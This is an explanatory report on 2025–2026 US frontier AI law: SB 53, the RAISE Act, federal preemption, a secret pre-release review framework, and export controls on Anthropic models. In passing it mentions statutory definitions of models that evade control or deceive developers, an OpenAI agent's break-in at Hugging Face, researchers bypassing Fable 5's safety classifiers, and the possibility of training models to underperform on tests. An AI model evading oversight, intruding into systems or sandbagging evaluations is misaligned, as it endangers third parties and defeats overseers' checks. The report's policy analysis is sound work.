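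California's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047, was stricter. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, mostly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and follow them. The think tank CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same pattern across the states, where the most demanding bills failed and modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

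### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. The total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run (AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). Any company that trains such a model is a "frontier developer" and has some duties. The heavier duties, and all the fines, apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with revenue below that level that spent $70 million on a training run would have to publish a short report about the model, but would face no fine under the Act if it didn't.

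The safety duties concern only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commits a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
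- or evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition may not cover a criminal who uses a model to find zero-day vulnerabilities and then carries out the attack personally, although fear of such attacks prompted the federal action of 2026.

A large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model crosses one, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. It must also cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

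The Act's main effect is to make a company's published framework legally binding, unlike a voluntary pledge. The state can sue a company that breaks its framework. But California does not set the thresholds or define acceptable risk, so a company can avoid violations by promising less. The 30-day rule makes any weakening of the framework public but does not prevent it.

A developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. No official has to approve the report, and the "system cards" that companies already publish with new models can serve as one.

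Developers have 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. An incident can count even if no one is harmed when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke such deception, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

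The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 is not known to have injured anyone. OpenAI may have had no duty to report the break-in to California unless the agent had also deceived the company in this way. The EU's code, however, requires a report on stolen weights even if nobody is hurt.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not silence or punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the Act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report. In court, the employee only has to show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company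 must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Other employees, such as an engineer who comes across a problem by chance, have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. The EU's AI Act allows a fine of €15 million against a company of about that size.

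### The RAISE Act after its amendment

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025 that would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. PYMNTS reported that the bill's maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. In her memorandum, Hochul complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026.

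The new text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases and copies most of California's law, including both thresholds, the framework and the transparency report. It is stricter than California's law about incidents, which a developer must report within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that one has happened.

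New York also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, to run the Act. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file with the office. The statement lists the company's names, addresses and contacts and, if the company is privately held, everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The system is a register rather than a licensing scheme, because the Act doesn't let the office reject a statement on the grounds that a model is dangerous.

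The developers share the office's costs, so its staffing doesn't depend on the state budget. The office can also write rules and add reporting duties without new legislation. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that parts of the Act remain "a marked departure" despite the effort to match California.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
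|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Ordinary incident report | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Register of developers | No | Yes, with renewal every two years |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the Act itself |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

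Neither California nor New York requires anyone outside a company to check whether it follows its framework. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to do this, starting in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). Its maximum penalties are the same as New York's.

### Compliance since January 2026

Most of the leading developers already had safety policies before SB 53 took effect. The evaluation group METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies with published policies in the month before the law took effect: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic also published a framework specifically for complying with SB 53. It had endorsed the bill despite having long argued for a federal framework.

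The law seems to have improved these documents somewhat. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, still found that some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. A framework with these weaknesses might still comply with SB 53, because the Act lets companies decide much of the content.

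In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public accusation of a breach. It said OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also act independently for long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

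The Midas Project responded that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release, according to Fortune (2026). This demand is reasonable, because a company that can interpret its own unclear promises after the fact is hardly bound by them. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, found the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but no public case under SB 53 appears to have followed by early December.

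It is also hard to know how many incidents companies have reported. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymous totals, starting in 2027.

The attorneys general who confronted OpenAI in 2026 mostly relied on other powers. In August, 15 states demanded answers about the Hugging Face break-in (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). In October, eight states sued the company under their laws against unfair and deceptive business practices over its claims that ChatGPT was safe (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). These laws were already in force and have no compute threshold, but they are better suited to misleading advertising than to a dangerous model whose developer has said little about it.

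### The December 2025 order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, three weeks before SB 53 took effect. The order, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of 50 different state regimes. Until Congress passes one, it directs federal agencies to act against state laws:

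- The attorney general must set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws and make the states that have them ineligible for part of their federal broadband funding. Other agencies must consider similar conditions for their grants.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs.
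- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.
- Two presidential advisers must draft a recommendation for Congress.

The order specifically criticises only one state law, a Colorado act against "algorithmic discrimination." But Commerce's list must also include laws that require developers to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are obvious candidates for the list because they consist mostly of disclosure duties.

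Most agencies were late. The Department of Justice was an exception, and its *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) memo created the task force on January 9, within the 30 days allowed. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April that the FTC and Commerce had missed their deadlines by more than a month. In June the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, reported that Commerce had still not issued its list or its notice on broadband funding. The missing list also delayed the FCC, whose 90-day deadline runs from the list's publication.

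### Why an order cannot preempt state law

Federal law can preempt, or displace, state law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which ranks the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law. The clause does not list executive orders. Congress can preempt a state law expressly. Courts also find preemption when a company cannot obey both laws, when the state law obstructs Congress's goals, or when Congress has taken over a whole field of regulation. An agency's regulation can also preempt state law, but only within the authority Congress has given the agency. Because Congress has passed no statute on frontier safety, SB 53 has little federal law to conflict with.

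Congress has also considered and rejected preemption. A group of Republican senators proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in the 2025 budget bill, and the Senate rejected it (Tech Policy Press, 2026) by a vote of 99 to 1. Under Justice Jackson's reasoning in the steel seizure case, a president who tried to impose the same moratorium alone would have little power to do so.

The administration therefore has to work through courts, agencies and grants. Commerce's list would not invalidate any law, as Baker Botts points out. A state law would stay enforceable until the Justice Department sued and won an injunction, which could take months or years.

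It could argue in such a suit that a state law unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all of those pigs live in other states.

A free speech challenge is more likely to succeed. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and moderate content such as hate speech. A developer could argue that SB 53 likewise forces it to state opinions about the dangers of its products. California could answer that test results and incident reports are facts about a product, and that governments have more freedom to make companies disclose such facts.

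The FTC proposed its policy statement in July 2026. Arnold & Porter (2026) explains that the FTC would consider it deceptive for a company to distort its model's outputs towards undisclosed aims, such as an ideological agenda. The FTC (2026) argues that federal law therefore impliedly preempts Colorado's act where the two conflict.

The digital rights group EFF (2026) argues that the FTC cannot override state laws that Congress has not preempted, and that the proposal would let a government agency decide which AI outputs are accurate enough. Stateline points out that Colorado had already repealed the provision in question. Even if a court accepted the theory, it would barely affect SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which don't regulate what a model's answers say.

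The FCC would face a similar problem. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit held that the commission could not bar states from passing their own internet rules where it had given up its own authority to regulate. Congress has also not clearly given the FCC authority over AI models. Withholding grants puts pressure on a state but does not void its law, and courts generally require Congress to have authorised any conditions attached to the grants.

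### The lawsuits so far

In the task force's first case, the Justice Department moved on April 24, 2026 to join a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI had filed against Colorado that month over its AI law. This was the department's first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, rather than that federal law preempted it. It claimed that the law made developers discriminate by race and sex, and also allowed them to discriminate to promote diversity, according to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues' *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026).

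No court ruled on this. Both sides asked for a pause because Colorado's legislature might change the law, and a magistrate judge suspended enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. The legislature then replaced the contested provision. The lawsuit may have sped up that change, although Colorado had already postponed the law once, before the task force existed.

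In August the department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that digitally undress people (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026)). By early December it appeared to have brought no case against the frontier laws of California, New York or Illinois. The federal campaign may have reduced the number of states that regulate AI, according to Tech Policy Press, but 29 states still enacted AI legislation in roughly the first half of 2026.

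### The March 2026 recommendations

On March 20, 2026, the White House published the recommendations to Congress that the December order had called for. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* stresses that they are non-binding and contain no instructions to federal agencies. EDUCAUSE Review's *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026) lists seven objectives, which include protecting children, containing energy costs and preempting state law. DLA Piper (2026) also includes preventing censorship, providing places for companies to test AI products, and training workers.

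The White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens," according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026). Alston & Bird (2026) adds that the request covers state laws regulating AI development, which would presumably include SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The recommendations include no federal requirement to publish frameworks or report incidents, so if Congress had adopted them as written, large developers would have lost their main American safety duties without any federal replacement.

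### One national rule or several state ones

A developer trains a frontier model once and sells it in every state, so the strictest state can end up setting the rule for people who never voted for its legislature. The dangers are also national, and the federal government has intelligence about foreign hackers and weapons programmes that California and New York lack. In a letter published by his office, Rep. Gabe Evans and fellow Republican Nick Langworthy count 145 AI-related state laws enacted in 2025, almost 50% more than the year before, and argue that conflicting rules weaken American companies against China.

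The complaint about conflicting rules is fair for AI law in general, but less so for the frontier statutes. The laws of California and New York share their thresholds and most of their wording, and Illinois modelled its own on them. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the three states have created "essentially a national framework." A company that reports every incident within 72 hours would meet both California's ordinary deadline and New York's. The revenue threshold spares start-ups most of the work. The laws could still diverge, since Illinois has already added audits and New York's office can add duties.

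States can also say that they are not obstructing a federal law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and California can accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard in place of its own. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress for a comprehensive framework for AI development, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office reported in *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026).

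Both sides therefore say they want a national law, and disagree mainly about what should happen until one passes. If Congress removed the state rules first, developers would have less reason to accept federal ones, and nobody could enforce a company's published framework in the meantime. A law that replaced the state duties as it removed them would avoid both problems. A bipartisan House draft does this by combining federal duties on catastrophic risk with a three-year bar on state laws aimed at model development (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*).

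## The June 2026 executive order and its unpublished framework

While Congress debated whether to override the state laws, the White House set up its own review of new frontier models. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from the public. Mythos was the first model to cause panic over these abilities, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), and by early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched it.

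The order invites developers to show such models to the government before release. It leaves the practical terms to a framework, which officials completed by August 1 but did not publish.

### What section 3 provides

The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the review in section 3. It gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the Pentagon) and Homeland Security 60 days to create a test and a voluntary framework. The Pentagon was to act through the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence agency, and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency.

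Section 3(a) calls for a "classified benchmarking process," meaning secret tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities." A model above a certain threshold is a "covered frontier model." The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The wording could mean that the director only sets the threshold. Just Security reads it as also giving the NSA the decision on whether each model is covered, and the order names no other official to make that decision.

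Agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate," but the order doesn't guarantee an explanation or provide an appeal.

Section 3(b) describes what a developer can do under the framework:

1. It can ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
2. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners."
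3. It can work with the government to select those partners, who get the model early.

Early access is meant to help defenders. If an electricity company gets a new model a few weeks before everyone else, it can find and fix flaws in its software before criminals have the same tool. Another part of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that might need access to covered models.

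The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no date for anyone else to get it. Just Security points out that news reports often misread the period as a review before public release. A developer that planned to give its partners a model on October 1 could give the government access from September 1, while the public might wait until November or later. Just Security warns that the government and a developer could restrict a model to themselves and the trusted partners indefinitely. The developer would have to agree to this, however, and few companies can afford to keep an expensive model from most of their customers.

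The order also has no criteria for choosing trusted partners. According to Just Security, the law firm A&O Shearman noticed this within a day and advised companies to approach the agencies early if they wanted to be chosen.

The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026) describes an earlier, stricter plan for a mandatory 90-day review. Press reports cited by Just Security describe the cut to 30 days as critical to winning the industry's support.

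### The disclaimer

Section 3(c) bars reading section 3 as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This is the main textual evidence that the review is voluntary, but it limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies have under other laws.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, in the June letter that led Anthropic to suspend two models worldwide. The letter was hard to reconcile with the order's promise of collaboration, but it did not violate section 3(c). Section 5 also says that the order creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue officials for breaking the order if they turned the review into a licence in practice.

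### Only cyber capability counts

The test in section 3 measures only cyber capability. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. The order doesn't mention loss of control either. The EU's code covers both dangers.

The narrow focus can be defended on practical grounds, because the government knew that models could find serious software flaws and the NSA had the expertise to test the models. The strongest general-purpose models also tend to be good at both hacking and biology, so a cyber threshold may cover most of the models that worry biologists. But a review designed around hacking could still miss their other capabilities.

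The Congressional Research Service also notes that major developers could decline to take part and that 30 days might be too short to find the dangers. It warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems would give hackers a new target.

Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) notes that the order also omits any role for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, although agencies must consult its parent, NIST. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, objected that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned." The NSA probably knows more than any civilian agency about how foreign spies break into computers, but it is much less used to explaining its decisions in public.

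### The clearinghouse

Section 2 of the order set up a second voluntary scheme, a clearinghouse in which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure work with the government to find software flaws, confirm them and distribute fixes. The White House announced it on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle.

Companies' willingness to share this information depends partly on legal protections in a 2015 cybersecurity law, which was due to expire on September 30, 2026 unless Congress renewed it. A senior official admitted that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged," according to the *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court filing by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that sued for records of both schemes.

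### GPT-5.6 and review without a framework

Officials began restricting releases before the framework was ready. OpenAI had spent about a month showing the government its plans for a new model family, GPT-5.6, when the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy and Office of the National Cyber Director asked it to limit the launch. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

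On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, about 20 companies according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the partners' participation had been "shared with the government." Axios reported that the government had approved the partners. The Decoder quotes a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis." The memo supports Axios' account and is probably more candid than the public announcement.

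OpenAI complied but objected in the same announcement, saying it did not think this kind of process "should become the long-term default" because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. It called the limited preview the best route to a broad release within weeks, and said it was working with the administration on a "repeatable process" for later models.

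OpenAI did not place GPT-5.6 in its most dangerous category. The company tested the strongest version, Sol, on the browsers Chromium and Firefox. Sol found bugs and some components of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests cannot cover every way of using a model. It also reported that Sol was competitive with an early version of Mythos on a test of hacking ability, while generating about a third as much text. Anthropic had withheld Mythos because of its hacking ability, so officials had good reason to look closely at Sol.

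On July 8 Axios reported, as quoted by the Center for American Progress, that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The German broadcaster DW reported the same day that American officials feared foreign militaries or intelligence services could use such models to find weaknesses in software. A thread on OpenAI's forum, *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, listed July 9 as the release date, 13 days after the preview began.

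The 13-day delay was short, but the government's role went beyond what section 3 describes. The order provides for early government access and joint selection of partners, but it doesn't provide for officials to clear a model for release to the general public. The agencies were also still working on the classified threshold, so OpenAI had no finished standard to meet and had to rely on what officials told it.

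### What is known about the framework

On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework is unclassified, but an official told Axios that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." Protect Democracy later used that remark in court. On August 4 White House staff went through the framework with selected companies. The AI Now Institute names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies with access to the details.

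Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft of the framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published in September, reports that companies sent back proposed changes. At the August meeting, officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the final version, so even the companies that took part were largely working from memory.

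What outsiders know comes from people briefed on the meetings. The main account is from August 4, in Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

| | The published order | The framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold for cyber capability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
| Open-weight models | No exemption | Exempt |
| Reviewers | The NSA's director decides on designation, in consultation with others | Officials from several parts of the administration |
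| Security during the review | Left to the framework | A high-security environment and detailed access logs |
| Trusted partners | Chosen jointly, with no criteria | Unknown |

Axios' sources said the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk." One of them later described the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean." The classified benchmark may be more precise, but a company would still have to guess when to approach the government. "National security risk" could also cover more than hacking, which would make the framework broader than the executive order behind it.

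The exemption for open-weight models has the same weakness as the one in the AI Diffusion Rule, because a developer could avoid the government's attention by publishing its model's weights. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, points out that the framework also leaves out the open Chinese models that worry Washington most. A voluntary American review could do little about those models, because their developers would be unlikely to submit them. But such a review could cover American open models before their release, when it would be most useful.

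Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open models. Some open-model companies might welcome this, since Nolan reports that they worry customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

Axios reports that another provision would limit employees' access to a model during the 30 days, but does not specify whose employees. Nolan thinks it may mean the developer's staff. Such a limit would address a real danger, because an unreleased model was partly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face that summer. But officials also asked companies to submit models as close to release as possible, and by then a developer's staff may have been using the model for months.

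Axios reported in September that the final version had no process for companies to publicly report incidents that their models cause before release. The Hugging Face break-in was one such incident.

### Requests to publish it

Several senators wrote to the administration in the summer asking for information about the framework, according to the Center for American Progress. On August 7 Protect Democracy filed requests with four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. It asked for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind the framework. The group had received nothing by September 1, and it sued.

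Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) lists the defendants as the Commerce and Treasury departments and the two White House offices that had asked OpenAI to limit its launch. The group asked the court to order the release of all non-exempt records by September 30. It argued that the executive order classifies only the benchmarking, and that officials had already shown the framework to private companies. This is a good argument against withholding the whole framework as classified, though the agencies could still claim other exemptions for parts of it, such as companies' confidential information.

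Twenty-eight organisations asked Trump to publish the framework in a September 9 letter released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that favours stronger AI rules. They ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which usually oppose regulation. The signatories accepted that the government might have to withhold parts for security or confidentiality. But they argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies, and that Congress needed to see it while writing its own rules.

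*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) also reports that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of their discussions. These companies have a stronger complaint than the public in one respect, because a start-up whose next model might qualify for review has to plan its launch without knowing what the review involves, while its largest competitors have read the document and commented on a draft.

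The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, after the White House had reached an accord with six companies. Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, then asked in the legal publication Lawfare which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

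In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. The EU declined to comment and the UK did not reply. The question matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute depends on early access to American models. As of early December 2026, the White House does not appear to have published the framework.

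### The case for secrecy

There is a good security argument for keeping the tests and thresholds secret. As The Next Web points out, a sophisticated adversary would learn from published criteria what the government checks and what it doesn't. Test questions written by the NSA could also reveal which software flaws and attack methods the agency knows about. A developer that knew the exact threshold could train its model to score just below it, or to do badly on the test while remaining good at similar tasks.

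This supports the classification in section 3(a), but it does not justify withholding the whole framework. The government could publish who conducts the review, how long it takes, how a company applies and how officials choose trusted partners without disclosing any test questions. An attacker would gain very little from this information, and the order already discloses the 30-day limit and the NSA's role.

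Secrecy also makes the framework easier to change. A new president would have to revoke the order publicly, but officials could rewrite the framework without anyone outside the participating companies knowing. They could also apply it differently to two developers, and neither would have a published text to cite in a complaint.

### Voluntary review or de facto licensing

De facto licensing means that developers wait for government approval before release even though no law requires them to. The journalist Timothy B. Lee applied the term to the American system on June 29, when GPT-5.6 was still in limited preview (Lee 2026, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a critic of regulation, told Nolan that the administration was heading for a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden.

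The administration says developers take part by choice, and the order's text supports this. The order imposes no penalty for refusing and gives no official the power to forbid a release. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. Developers also have their own reasons to cooperate, because government experts can find flaws that a company has missed. OpenAI and Anthropic had been sharing models with government testers since 2024, and Altman publicly endorsed the order when it came out.

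Conner replies that developers had seen what could happen to a company that displeased the government. The letter to Anthropic had forced two models off the market two weeks before OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6. OpenAI knew that Commerce could send it a similar letter and that a court would probably give it little help. Conner argues that a White House request carries an implicit threat under these conditions.

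For GPT-5.6, the critics have the better argument. OpenAI had planned an open launch, and Altman called the change "bad news." The company delayed a product it considered safe enough to sell, let the government approve individual customers, and launched broadly only after officials agreed. OpenAI may well have cooperated without the threat, but no law required it to wait for approval.

The framework that followed is harder to judge. One delayed launch in an improvised process does not show how officials treat later models, and the framework may have made their decisions more predictable, as OpenAI hoped. The best test would be a developer that declined the review and released a covered model anyway. The scheme would look voluntary if the government did nothing, but would be hard to distinguish from licensing if Commerce responded with an export-control letter.

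Secrecy makes a licensing system easier to abuse. Conner gives the example of a president who secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. A president could also hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. These hypothetical examples show why the criteria for trusted partners matter at least as much as the technical threshold.

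Conner does not object to government power over dangerous models. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

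## The export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night. Commerce withdrew the requirement 18 days later, before any court had ruled on whether the department had the power to impose it.

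### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was the public version. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitored its conversations and blocked requests that looked like hacking, including many harmless ones.

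The US government had helped test these safeguards before the launch. It had also approved the release, according to a person close to the company quoted in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn. Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one.

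The two sides disagree about what happened next. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says officials gave the company only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. The person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government contacted the company on Friday, June 12. If that was the first contact, Anthropic had only hours to consider any request.

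Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that day. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located," according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not describe the weakness or explain how it endangered national security. The law firm Spencer Fane says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic wrote only that the order took effect immediately.

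### Why Americans lost access too

A "foreign person" under the export rules is anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, wherever they live. The licence requirement therefore applied to an Indian engineer on a work visa in Seattle as well as to a user in Mumbai. It also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein points out that they could include the researchers best placed to repair the safeguards.

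Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. An internet address or a billing address may show where a customer is, but not the customer's nationality. Many people also use a model through another company's product, and Anthropic may know nothing about them. Because any mistake could bring criminal penalties, the only safe way to comply that evening was to shut out everyone. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* calls the order "tantamount to a blanket ban" on models of this class.

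Reddie (2026) suggests in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. The shutdown made the order more visible to American customers. But whatever its motives, Anthropic could not have built a nationality check for hundreds of millions of users in 90 minutes.

### How serious was the danger?

The government had good reason to worry about the underlying model. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and better than "all but the most skilled human security experts." Fable 5 made the same model available to the public, with safeguards to block those abilities. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic with no obvious reason to exaggerate, had now found a weakness in those safeguards.

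Nobody could be sure that Friday whether the vulnerability was minor or the first sign of a larger one. Waiting could give a foreign intelligence service time to look for flaws in American banks or power grids, and a later order would not undo the damage. An unnecessary order would deprive customers of two new models for a while, though they could go back to older ones. Mayer Brown, though sceptical of Commerce's legal reasoning, accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the fear of foreign military intelligence a factual basis.

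Anthropic later found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit one. If these tests are right, foreign hackers could already get from other models whatever the restrictions on Fable 5 denied them. On June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government in an open letter to lift the restrictions.

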